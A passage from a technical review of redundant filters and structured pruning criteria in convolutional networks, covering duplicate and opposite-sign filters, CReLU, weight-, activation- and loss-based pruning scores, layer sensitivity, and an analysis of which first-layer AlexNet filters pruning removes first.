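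*Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) presents a more general method that works with activations. It uses regression to estimate the removed maps from the remaining ones, then adds the result to the next layer's weights. Apart from a small stabilising term, an exact copy gets a coefficient of 1, which gives v₁ + v₂ again. In the earlier example, c gets coefficients of 1 for both a and b, so the method can remove c even though c has no duplicate. Unlike Kim and colleagues' method, which needs only the weights, this one needs sample images.

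Other methods create duplicates in order to remove them. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Filter Correlations for Deep Model Compression*, find the most correlated pairs of filters, train the network to make them more correlated, and drop one from each pair. Ding, Ding and colleagues, in *Centripetal SGD for Pruning Very Deep Convolutional Networks with Complicated Structure*, train groups of filters until they become identical. The need for such methods suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce enough exact copies.

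### Pairs with opposite signs

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for the filter closest to the opposite of each filter in AlexNet. In the first layer, every filter had a partner with almost the reverse pattern. Chance can't explain this, because among 96 random filters with 363 weights each, a filter's most negative cosine similarity would typically be about −0.13. The pairing weakened with depth and had largely faded by the later layers.

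When two filters are near negatives of each other, their weights correlate at nearly −1, so a measure that ignores signs counts them as duplicates. But their activations carry different information, because each filter responds to edges that the other ignores. The second layer can add the two maps, as complex Gabor units do, or subtract them to determine which side of an edge is dark. Without one of the filters, the layer can't use the other to tell an edge of the missing kind from a flat patch.

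The ReLU also changes the correlation between filters' outputs. Two exactly opposite filters without biases have a correlation of −1 before the ReLU. If their outputs before the ReLU are normally distributed around zero, the correlation after it is −0.47. If those outputs are more like an edge filter's, with 0 for nine patches out of ten and √10 or −√10 equally often for the rest, the correlation after the ReLU is −0.05.

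Shang and colleagues designed the CReLU (concatenated ReLU) activation to avoid storing the same pattern twice. It turns each filter's output z into two maps, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so a layer with 48 filters supplies 96 maps. In AlexNet, this would halve the weights and multiplications in the first layer but save nothing in the second, which would still receive 96 maps. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) points out that having these two maps is equivalent to having z and |z|, since ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2 and ReLU(−z) = (|z| − z)/2.

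On CIFAR-10, a network with CReLU and half as many filters had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original. Its parameters fell from 1.4 million to 0.7 million. The ImageNet experiments used a network similar to AlexNet but made only of convolutional layers:

| Version | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU in every layer | 41.8% | 9.4 million |
| CReLU in layers 1–4 | 39.8% | 10.1 million |
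| CReLU in every layer, with half the filters | 40.9% | 4.7 million |

Extending CReLU from the first four layers to the first seven or nine, with the same number of filters, gave slightly worse results, as expected if the pairs are mainly in early layers. Using only the absolute value in the first four layers gave an error of 41.1%, so the sign of the response matters too.

When a network was trained with CReLU in its first four layers, the filters in those layers were no more opposed to one another than random filters. This is good evidence that ReLU causes the pairing, because the pairs disappeared once CReLU made them unnecessary. In a network with CReLU in its first seven layers, the second layer's weights for the positive and negative maps of the same first-layer filter had an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.17 for unrelated maps. The second layer therefore doesn't simply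 add the two maps, which would require identical weights.

### Counts in trained networks

In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017) counted near-duplicate filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They linked any two filters whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, and treated each connected set as one group. At a threshold of 0.9, the first layer of a fully connected network had 91 groups when the network had 100 units, 277 with 500 units, and only 356 with 1,000 units.

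Convolutional networks gave a different result. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried 100, 500 and 1,000 filters in the first layer, but near-duplicates were not very common there, and they found none in the second layer. In the fully connected network, merging filters worked better than deleting those with small weights. Deletion worked as well or better in the convolutional network, because any similarity threshold low enough to produce many merges also merged filters that were too different.

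Even these counts may overstate duplication, because linking can form chains. If filters A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, all three join one group, but the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62.

Xu and colleagues found clear groups of similar filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but much less grouping in the first. This was true of both the filters' weights and their outputs. This fits Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that early layers have more varied filters than late ones. Wang and colleagues found many correlated channels in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but they measured activations, which can correlate even when weights do not.

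Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018), in *RePr*, found redundancy in a network too small for its task. It had two convolutional layers of 32 filters each and reached only 58.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Canonical correlation analysis showed strong overlap between activations in both layers, especially the second, with several correlations close to 1. They attribute the redundancy to inefficient training, since a network that can't fit the data has no obvious spare capacity.

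Prakash and colleagues also switched off each filter in turn. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point for most first-layer filters, by more than 4 points for a few, and by less than 1 point for most second-layer filters. They concluded that even this network could be pruned without significant loss, but the ablations don't establish that for the first layer. The network is only 48 points above the 10% accuracy of random guessing, and 32 losses of 1 point would add up to 32 points. The combined loss could also be larger than the sum of the individual losses, because if two filters can each stand in for the other, removing one may not affect accuracy while removing both lowers it a lot.

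Prakash and colleagues also scored each filter's overlap by averaging the absolute values of its cosine similarities with the other filters in its layer. This score treats opposite filters as complete duplicates. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking by ablation, so similar weights are only a moderate guide to which filters a network can lose.

In *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, Imamura and Arizumi (2021) report a much larger reduction. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Its first layer has 64 filters with three colour sheets each, or 192 sheets in total. They enlarged the sheets from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, replaced each with the closest Gabor pattern, and continued training. This training could change a sheet only through its Gabor settings, such as angle, stripe width, position and strength. They then removed sheets as long as accuracy fell by no more than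 0.2 percentage points.

On average, 29.4 of the 192 sheets were enough. (A table in the same paper gives a higher removal rate, which would leave about 17.) When Imamura and Arizumi removed whole filters instead, 13.2 of the 64 remained. With ordinary retraining of the enlarged layer, they could remove only 49% of the filters, leaving about 33. Much of the reduction therefore came from the Gabor constraint rather than from redundancy in the ordinary layer.

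Each 7 × 7 sheet has 49 weights, so 29.4 of them contain about 1,440, compared with 1,728 in the original 192 sheets. One large sheet can also hold a pattern that the original network had to assemble over several layers. The result therefore doesn't mean that 163 of the original sheets were duplicates. A narrower layer apparently has a smaller share of filters that can be removed. In a ResNet-20, which has only 16 first-layer filters, the same procedure removed half of them, compared with 14% after ordinary retraining.

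Some newer networks that use depthwise filters repeat patterns far more. Each depthwise filter processes only one input map, and a separate 1 × 1 layer then combines the results. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the thousands of depthwise filters in such networks are versions of eight patterns, with different scales and an added constant. Networks with these eight patterns frozen reached over 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

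Repeated depthwise filters can't be merged into one operation because, as *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) explains, each one is applied to a different input map. Two identical edge filters produce different outputs when one is applied to a map of fur texture and the other to a map of blue areas. A network can store the shared pattern once, but it still has to calculate both outputs.

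### Why training produces duplicates

All the filters in a layer follow the same training rule and differ only in their starting weights and their connections to the next layer. Xu and colleagues argue that if this rule leads to only a few stable patterns and the layer has more filters than patterns, some filters must end up with the same pattern. Very small starting weights strengthen the effect. In their MNIST experiment, which used such weights, the 32 filters converged towards a single pattern and its opposite.

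Filters that become similar during training may also separate again. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' 500-unit fully connected network, the filters began nearly orthogonal, formed groups when the error first dropped sharply, and then gradually became more distinct. Xu and colleagues describe the same sequence in other small networks, where the number of groups grows during training. Near-copies in a finished network may therefore be filters that never separated.

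Weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights, can make filters more similar late in training. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) tracks 200 units in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four data points. The units' amplitudes, or strengths, had nearly stopped changing after about 16,000 passes through the data, but their directions kept converging towards a few shared directions long afterwards. An ImageNet network trains on over a million images for far fewer passes, so its filters may not converge much in this way.

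Dropout switches off random units during training, and the evidence on whether it encourages duplicates is mixed. Xu and colleagues report that it does, and suggest that the remaining units learn to replace the ones switched off. But in RoyChowdhury and colleagues' 1,000-unit network, the number of groups rose from 356 without dropout to 384 with a dropout rate of 0.8, so there were slightly fewer duplicates. Xu and colleagues' dropout experiments used a different activation function and a much simpler task, which may explain the disagreement.

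### Do spare filters help training?

A wide network may train better than a narrow one even if the finished network doesn't need all its filters, partly because duplicates give training more ways to reduce the error. Suppose training a narrow network stalls at a point where the gradient is zero. Replacing one filter with two copies, whose outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ add up to the original weight v, leaves every output unchanged and the gradient still zero. But the two copies can now become different. Xu and colleagues describe a proof that such a split never reduces the number of directions in which the error curves downwards and may increase it, so the wider network can sometimes escape from a point where the narrow one was stuck.

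They also trained two-layer networks of different widths to fit a simple curve, with 50 runs per width. The networks tended to stall at similar error levels whatever their width, but the wider ones spent more of their training at the lower levels.

Prakash and colleagues tried to make better use of the spare filters. Their training method, RePr, removes the 30% of filters with the most overlap, trains the rest for a while, and then puts the removed filters back with new weights orthogonal to the others. Repeating this three times reduced a VGG-16's top-1 error on ImageNet from 31.3% to 25.5%, and a ResNet-50's from 23.7% to 22.4%. The method removed more filters from deep layers than from early ones, so these gains are weak evidence about the first layer.

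In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, RePr raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.4%. Penalising overlap between filters during ordinary training raised it only to 72.8%, so reduced overlap probably doesn't fully explain RePr's gain. Training the network to imitate a larger one raised accuracy to 74.8%, even though it increased overlap. Combining this method with RePr raised accuracy to 83.1%.

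## How do pruning methods choose filters, and what does it cost in early layers?

A pruning method scores every filter using a rule, called its criterion, and removes the filters with the lowest scores. Some criteria use only a filter's weights. Others need images because they measure the filter's activations or its effect on the network's errors. Different criteria often pick different filters, although the choice can matter surprisingly little after long fine-tuning.

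### Scoring a filter by its weights

The simplest criterion, which Li and colleagues used, is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, known as the L1 norm:

‖w‖₁ = Σ |wᵢ|

Pruning by L1 norm assumes that filters with small weights produce weak activation maps, which contribute little to the next layer. The L2 norm, the filter's length ‖w‖, gives almost the same results. Li and colleagues saw a difference in only one layer of VGG-16, the second, where the L1 norm worked slightly better.

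A weak feature map can still matter if the next layer amplifies it. In a plain ReLU network, one can divide a filter's weights and bias by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights for that filter's map by 10. The output stays the same, but the filter's L1 norm falls by 90%.

*Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues that pruning filters by norm works only if the norms vary widely and the smallest are close to zero. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, most norms were between 0.8 and 1.0, so even the lowest-ranked filters had substantial weights. The first layer of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 had many filters with norms of around 0.000001. Those filters are almost certainly safe to remove, though their order in the ranking means little.

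He and colleagues instead remove the filters that the others can most easily replace. For each filter x, they add up its distances to all filters wⱼ in the layer,

g(x) = Σⱼ ‖x − wⱼ‖,

and remove the filters with the smallest sums. These lie closest to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. The assumption is that the remaining filters can jointly represent one near the centre.

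Different pruning criteria can choose different filters to remove. The table shows this with three invented filters of two weights each: A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0.9) and C = (0.3, −0.3). Its last row uses the standard deviation of the weights, one of four criteria in *Bonsai* (2026), a framework for speeding up convolutional networks.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | C |
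| Summed distance to the others | 1.58 | 1.49 | 2.87 | B |
| Standard deviation of the weights | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | A |

A and B are nearly the same filter, so a network can use either one in place of the other. C is the only filter that responds strongly to a difference between its inputs. For the input (1, −1), it gives 0.6, compared with 0 for A and 0.1 for B. If the inputs are a pixel's red and green values, C is a colour filter and the other two measure brightness. Pruning by L1 norm removes C because its weights are small, while pruning by standard deviation removes A because its weights are all the same.

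A filter can be near the centre of a layer without being close to any other filter. Among (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0), the last has the smallest summed distance, but no other filter is close to it. In any layer made up of opposite pairs w and −w, the geometric median is zero, because each pair's total distance ‖x − w‖ + ‖x + w‖ reaches its minimum, 2‖w‖, at x = 0. The criterion therefore tends to remove filters with small weights, much as the L1 norm does. Since nearly all of AlexNet's first-layer filters have an approximate opposite, the two criteria may agree more there than in the example.

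Later methods compare filters more locally. *SPRUNN* (2026) describes one that measures a filter's similarity only to its nearest neighbours, and another that sorts filters into clusters and keeps one from each. The paper argues that similarity suits filter pruning, but that existing measures still don't reliably identify redundant filters.

### Scoring a filter by its effects

Activation criteria are based on the assumption that a filter matters little if it responds weakly or rarely. Two examples are the mean of a filter's activation maps and the average percentage of zeros in them. Suppose an edge filter outputs 520 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere, while another filter outputs 10 everywhere. The edge filter has a lower mean (5.2 versus 10) and more zeros (99% versus 0%), so both criteria would remove it first. But the other filter's constant output carries no information about the image,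 and a bias in the next layer could replace it. The standard deviation of the activations is 52 for the edge filter and 0 for the constant one, so ranking by standard deviation would remove the constant filter instead.

Entropy also detects filters whose average output is constant across images. The method divides the range of that output into intervals, finds the share pⱼ of images in each, and calculates the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. If every image falls into the same interval, the entropy is zero.

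The most direct criterion is to remove each filter in turn and measure the damage. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning*, define the CAR index of filter i as

CAR(i) = accuracy of the full network − accuracy without filter i.

One can also measure the change in the loss, the error score that training minimises. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer for an image switches between right and wrong, but the loss also rises when the network becomes less confident in a correct answer. Both measurements require running the test images through the network again for every filter.

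Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, estimate the change in loss without removing anything. Removing a filter changes its activation from h to 0. If the loss C changed in a straight line along the way, the size of the change would be

|ΔC| ≈ |h · ∂C/∂h|.

The method scores each filter with a Taylor approximation. It multiplies each activation h by the gradient of the loss C with respect to it, ∂C/∂h, averages the products over all positions in the filter's activation map, takes the absolute value, and then averages over images. Training already computes these gradients, so the method can score all filters at once.

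Taking the absolute value before averaging matters because a trained network's gradients average to roughly zero. If h · ∂C/∂h is 1 for one image and −1 for another, the plain average is 0, but the average absolute value is 1. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version that scores each filter by Σ (gᵢwᵢ)², where wᵢ are the filter's weights and gᵢ are their gradients.

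The straight-line assumption can fail. If the loss is C = (h − 1)² and h = 1, the slope is zero, so the estimated change is zero, but removing the filter sets h to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 1. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, uses the curvature of the loss instead and correctly estimates the change as ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, but curvature takes longer to calculate than slope.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared several pruning criteria with the measured change in loss, using a VGG-16 they had fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species and an AlexNet that classified ImageNet photographs. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

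| Criterion | VGG-16, first layer | VGG-16, average over layers | AlexNet, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor approximation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Mean activation | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Size of weights | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Percentage of zeros | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.06 |

In VGG-16's first layer, the Taylor approximation is almost as good as measuring the damage from removing each filter, and weight size is a poor guide. In AlexNet, weight size does about as well as the Taylor approximation, and the activation criteria are nearly useless. A criterion that works in one network may therefore fail in another. Molchanov and colleagues expected the percentage of zeros to work badly in first layers, because Gabor-like filters have similar percentages whatever the network's task.

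### Ranking once or after every removal

Removing one filter can change how much the others matter. Suppose filters P and Q are copies of each other. Removing either one lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, removing both lowers it by 20, and removing an unrelated filter R lowers it by 5. A method that ranks the filters once and removes two will choose P and Q, and lose 20 points. A greedy method removes P and then measures again. Removing Q would now lower accuracy by another 19 points, so it removes R instead, for a total loss of about 6 points.

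Similarity criteria have the same problem. In the example with A, B and C, B and A have the smallest summed distances. Removing both at once leaves only C, so the layer loses the pattern that A and B shared.

He et al. select filters in this way, but they set them to zero instead of deleting them, continue training, and select again after each pass through the images. A wrongly chosen filter can therefore recover. *Convolutional Neural Network Pruning Using Filter Attenuation* (2020) describes a version that only weakens the selected filters at each step. In its VGG experiment, some filters survived despite being selected several times.

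Re-ranking a layer's remaining filters by L1 norm after removing some doesn't change their order unless fine-tuning has changed the weights, because each filter's norm depends only on its own weights. Removing filters can change the ranking in the next layer, whose filters lose the weights for the removed feature maps. Li and colleagues got higher accuracy when they left those weights out of the next layer's norms, especially when they removed many filters.

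Molchanov and colleagues tested re-ranking in 2019 on a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Removing 10,000 filters in a single step and then fine-tuning gave a top-1 error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed the filters in small groups and updated the scores in between. In a ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, fixed rankings were also clearly worse than updated ones.

Greedy measurement is slow but feasible for one layer. To remove 20 of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters, it tests 96 networks, then 95, and so on down to 77, for a total of 1,730. Testing every possible set of 20 filters would take about 2 × 10²⁰ networks. The greedy method can miss the best set, for instance when two filters cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone does damage.

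Molchanov and colleagues compared greedy pruning with a search of every possible combination of filters in the first layer of LeNet3, a small network with 16 first-layer filters and 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they removed only a few filters, the best combination was not significantly better than the greedy choice. This supports the greedy approach of Abbasi-Asl and Yu, although AlexNet's first layer has six times as many filters.

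Re-ranking also tends to preserve variety. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) reports that greedy pruning by the CAR index removed 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer before accuracy fell to 54%, and that it tended to keep at least one filter from each group of similar filters.

Removing some filters slightly lowers the loss, which suggests that they do harm. A signed measure such as the CAR index removes these filters first, whereas an absolute measure starts with the filters whose removal changes the loss least in either direction. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2016 that the absolute measure preserved more accuracy in VGG-16. However, they ranked the filters only once, so errors could build up that a greedy method would have detected.

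### How sensitivity varies between layers

In *Lazy Evaluation of Convolutional Filters* (2016), Leroux, Bohez and colleagues tested one layer at a time in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, setting that layer's weakest activation maps to zero for each image. In the last convolutional layer, they could ignore up to 80% of the 512 filters and lose only 0.4% in accuracy. Ignoring filters in the first layers reduced accuracy far more, and the fourth layer was even more sensitive than the first.

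Leroux and colleagues chose different filters for each image, so the 80% doesn't mean that one could delete 410 filters. A filter that detects feathers is useless for most photographs but important for those of birds. Early filters are less specialised, since almost every photograph contains edges.

Li and colleagues removed the same filters for all images, one layer at a time, from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer with 512 filters could lose at least 60% of them without affecting accuracy, and almost 90% with retraining. The first layer was also robust, more so than the next few. They suggest that the network learns fewer useful first-layer filters from a simple dataset like CIFAR-10 than from ImageNet. They add that removing 80% of the first layer's filters still leaves 12 maps, more than the three colour channels the layer receives. The same cut in the second layer reduces 64 maps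 to 12, which may lose much of the information.

Other experiments with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 gave a different result for the first layer. According to *Novel Adaptive Binary Search Strategy-First Hybrid Pyramid- and Clustering-Based CNN Filter Pruning* (2020), the earlier a layer is, the smaller the share of its filters it can lose. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018), which removes similar filters, lists the first layer among the most sensitive to pruning. After 30 passes of retraining, accuracy recovered better from cuts in sensitive late layers than from cuts in layers 1, 3 and 4.

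The 2020 experiment used the same criterion as Li and colleagues, removing the filters with the smallest weights, so the criterion can't explain why their results differ. The difference might come from training, since the 2020 network had an accuracy of 91.6% before pruning and Li and colleagues' network had 93.25%.

Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Pre-training on the Pruning*, show that a network's training history can change where it tolerates pruning. They compared two VGG-16s on CIFAR-10, one of them pre-trained on ImageNet, and kept pruning each as long as its accuracy stayed within 1% of the starting value. The pre-trained network shrank from 15.0 million weights to 3.4 million, and the other only to 8.3 million. In the pre-trained network, all the pruned convolutional layers were among the last six, whereas the other lost filters from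 the fourth layer onwards. Neither lost any from the first three layers, but this partly reflects the researchers' choice, because they used a sensitivity analysis to decide where to prune.

Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used a different method in *Pruning Filter in Filter* and concluded that most of the redundancy in VGG-19 is in the middle layers. They divided each 3 × 3 filter into nine "stripes", one for each position in the grid, and trained the network with a penalty that pushed unnecessary stripes towards zero. Most surviving filters in the middle layers kept only one stripe, while those near the input kept several. This is better evidence about the shape of the filters than about how many a network needs, since a filter with one stripe can still combine many maps in an important way.

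The pattern also differs in the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7, or 3,136 stripes. Pruning kept only 324 stripes (10%), a smaller share than in any other listed layer, but all 64 activation maps remained. The weights near the border of a large Gabor-like filter are small, which may explain why pruning could remove so many stripes.

A sensitive layer can still contain a few unnecessary filters. Molchanov and colleagues measured the importance of all 4,224 filters in a VGG-16 network trained to classify birds. The typical filter was more important in early layers than in late ones, but every layer had some filters that hardly mattered. In the first layer, removing certain filters even lowered the training loss slightly. A layer's average importance therefore doesn't predict how much the loss will change when its least important filters are removed.

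### What a first-layer filter costs to keep

First-layer filters have few weights, but the network applies them at many positions. The table compares the savings from removing one filter in a standard VGG-16, which takes 224 × 224-pixel images.

| Filter removed | Weights saved | Multiplications saved per image |
|---|---|---|
| One of 64 in the first layer | 603 | 30.3 million |
| One of 512 in the last convolutional layer | 205,312 | 1.1 million |

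Removing the first-layer filter saves its 27 weights and the 9 weights that each of the 64 second-layer filters applies to its map. The network uses these 603 weights at all 50,176 positions. Removing the last-layer filter saves 4,608 weights of its own, but the network uses them at only 196 positions. Most of the weights saved by removing it are in the next, fully connected layer, which uses each of them once.

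Sparing the first layer therefore hardly affects the size of the pruned network, but makes it somewhat slower. When Li and colleagues removed half of the first-layer filters from their smaller VGG-16, they saved about 6% of the network's multiplications and 0.1% of its weights. The same trade-off appears in the two networks of Hubens and colleagues. The pre-trained one ended up with less than half as many weights as the other, but needed slightly more arithmetic (421 million operations against 398 million) because its early layers were still intact.

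*SBPF* (2022) reports no obvious relationship between a layer's sensitivity and its share of the arithmetic in VGG-16, and recommends that when two layers are equally sensitive, the one that requires more arithmetic should be pruned. Molchanov and colleagues build this preference into the score by subtracting a small penalty proportional to the arithmetic the filter requires. In AlexNet, the penalty is about four times as large for a first-layer filter as for one in the last convolutional layer, so it shifts pruning towards the input.

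### Random pruning and recovery

A criterion that identifies unimportant filters should do better than random choice. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, tested this on a VGG-16 with 69.9% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They pruned eleven convolutional layers, including the first, and fine-tuned after pruning each one. Then they fine-tuned the whole network for 12 passes through a tenth of the training images. The table shows the network's final accuracy.

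| Criterion | 25% of filters removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Percentage of zeros | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Entropy | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only the L1 norm was better than random choice at all three levels, by about 2 points, and that advantage nearly disappeared with all the training images. In a ResNet-50, random choice was slightly better than the L1 norm. Mittal and colleagues conclude that pruned networks recover because the remaining filters adapt, and that the criterion contributes little to the recovery.

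They also tested which layers need retraining after pruning. When they halved VGG-16 and retrained all its layers, accuracy reached 67%. Retraining only the convolutional layers gave 66.2%, but retraining only the fully connected layers gave 8%. Retraining just the pruned layer and its two neighbours gave 57.9%, probably because adjusting one layer requires adjusting the next.

Before fine-tuning, random pruning generally did no more damage than the other criteria, but in the first four layers pruning by L1 norm did less damage than random pruning. Mittal and colleagues suspect that these layers have too few filters to prune carelessly, and they advise against pruning them because the savings are small compared with the loss of accuracy. That advice is better suited to making a network smaller than to making it faster, because the four layers hold only 0.2% of a standard VGG-16's weights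 but account for about 30% of its multiplications.

Their comparison leaves out both the Taylor approximation and measured loss. Molchanov and colleagues had compared the Taylor approximation with random pruning in 2016, using AlexNet on ImageNet. With 100 training updates after each removal, networks pruned with the Taylor approximation were 1 to 10 percentage points more accurate than randomly pruned networks with the same number of filters. For the same amount of arithmetic, the advantage was only 0 to 4 points. Both methods did much better with 1,000 updates.

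The choice of criterion matters most when the pruned network is not fine-tuned. Li and colleagues found that removing the smallest filters from VGG-16 preserved more accuracy than random removal in most layers, and in every layer when they removed 90%. Removing the largest filters was much worse. But in LeNet3, Molchanov and colleagues found that removing filters with small weights was as bad as removing filters at random, while the Taylor approximation came close to measured loss.

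Abbasi-Asl and Yu fine-tuned only briefly and left the surviving filters in the pruned layer unchanged, so the choice of filters could matter more in their experiments than in those of Mittal and colleagues.

In *Entropy Induced Pruning Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lu, Guan and colleagues (2024) consider random selection good enough within a layer and focus on how many filters to remove from each. Starting from a ResNet-50 trained for one pass through ImageNet, their method reached a final accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 72.2% for the L1 norm and 71.9% for the Taylor approximation. The pruned networks differed somewhat in size, and criteria that depend on trained weights are at a disadvantage so early in training.

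The method's way of setting pruning rates is doubtful for first layers. It averages each filter's weights for each input channel to a single number, so a slice with rows of −1, 0, 1 becomes 0 and the edge pattern is lost. It then applies singular value decomposition to these averages, calculates the entropy of the rescaled singular values, and divides by the number of filters to get a score for the layer. A lower score means a higher pruning rate. VGG-16's first layer receives three colour channels, so it has only three singular values and its score can be at most (ln 3)/64 = 0.017. The second layer has 64 singular values, so its maximum is (ln 64)/64 = 0.065. The reported scores, 0.016 and 0.064, are close to these limits. The method therefore gives the first layer four times the pruning rate of the second, mainly because images have three colour channels.

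Recent work has moved towards choosing criteria and pruning rates automatically. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) selects among four criteria separately for each layer, and more than halves the arithmetic operations in several ResNets on CIFAR-10. *B-FPGM* (2025) applies the geometric-median criterion to a face detector and searches automatically for one pruning rate per group of layers. *Bonsai* scores every layer, either before any pruning or after pruning the preceding layers.

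Both *Bonsai* and the loss-aware method include the first layer, but the accuracy of the whole pruned network can't show which criterion works best there, because the first layer has so few of the filters. In a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, it has 16 of about 1,100. Finding the best criterion for early filters requires pruning the first layer alone, as Molchanov and colleagues did with LeNet3 and Abbasi-Asl and Yu did with AlexNet.

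## Which early filters does pruning remove first?

When Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned AlexNet's first layer one filter at a time, 15 of the first 20 filters they removed were colour filters. About half of the layer's 96 filters respond to colour, so a random 20 would include about ten, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the result comes from one trained network, one pruning criterion and labels assigned by eye, and nobody seems to have repeated the count.

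### The pruning procedure

Abbasi-Asl and Yu took a trained AlexNet from the model library of Caffe, a deep-learning program. They pruned one layer at a time and left the others whole. In each round, they measured each remaining filter's CAR index, the accuracy the network loses without that filter, and removed the filter with the lowest index. In some runs, they also fine-tuned the network.

Choosing the lowest of 96 scores favours filters that happen to matter little for the images used to calculate those scores, so measuring accuracy on the same images would overstate the pruned network's accuracy. Abbasi-Asl and Yu therefore calculated the CAR index on half of their images and reported accuracy on the other half. They call these ImageNet's test images, but the contest's organisers kept the test labels private, so the images were probably the 50,000 validation images, with 25,000 in each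 half.

Each round of pruning the first layer took 45 minutes on average, and pruning the whole layer took 72 hours on one graphics card. Removing five filters per round cut the total to 14 hours, with little or no loss of accuracy.

They compared the CAR index with three simpler criteria. The first is random removal, which they repeated ten times. The second removes the filters with the smallest average incoming weights, meaning the filters' own weights. If the average uses absolute values, it ranks filters in the same order as the L1 norm of Li and colleagues, because all filters in a layer have the same number of weights. The third removes the filters with the smallest average outgoing weights, which the next layer applies to their activation maps.

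### How many filters AlexNet can lose

The table shows how many filters remained in each layer when accuracy had fallen from 57% to 54%.

| Layer | Original | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | CAR index | CAR index with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 256 | 223 | 217 | 189 | 153 |
| 3 | 384 | 342 | 334 | 287 | 214 |
| 4 | 384 | 332 | 346 | 279 | 225 |
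| 5 | 256 | 220 | 222 | 171 | 176 |

Without fine-tuning, pruning by the CAR index removed 14 first-layer filters, compared with eight for the better of the two weight criteria. Fine-tuning raised the CAR number to 38, even though the surviving first-layer filters couldn't change. In the fifth layer, pruning with fine-tuning left slightly more filters than pruning without it. This is odd because extra training should help, but differences of a few filters in this table probably mean little.

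Abbasi-Asl and Yu write that their compression ratio (the original number of filters divided by the remaining number) was 21% to 43% higher than the benchmark methods' ratios. Their table shows a smaller advantage over the better weight criterion, 7% in the first layer (88/82) and 29% in the fifth (220/171).

Removing half of a layer's filters widened the CAR index's accuracy advantage over outgoing weights to 16 to 25 percentage points, depending on the layer. With fine-tuning, these networks reached 50% to 52% accuracy.

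They also combined the CAR index with Deep Compression, which sets small weights to zero and stores the rest in fewer bits. At 54% accuracy, this reduced storage by a factor of 8 for the first layer and 21 for the third.

### Could the colour filters be a coincidence?

Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 15 in the first layer and 14 in the second were colour filters. The first-layer filters with the highest CAR indices covered many orientations and spatial frequencies. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape is often of first-order importance for recognising objects.

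These counts mean little without the number of colour filters in the whole layer. If 75% of the layer's filters were colour filters, removing 20 filters at random would take out 15 colour filters on average. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each count when every set of 20 filters is equally likely to be removed.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With four filters, two of them colour filters, there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs. Only one pair consists of both colour filters, so random removal of two filters would choose it one time in six. For a layer of 96 filters with K colour filters, the probability that a random 20 include exactly k of them is

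P(k) = C(K, k) · C(96 − K, 20 − k) / C(96, 20).

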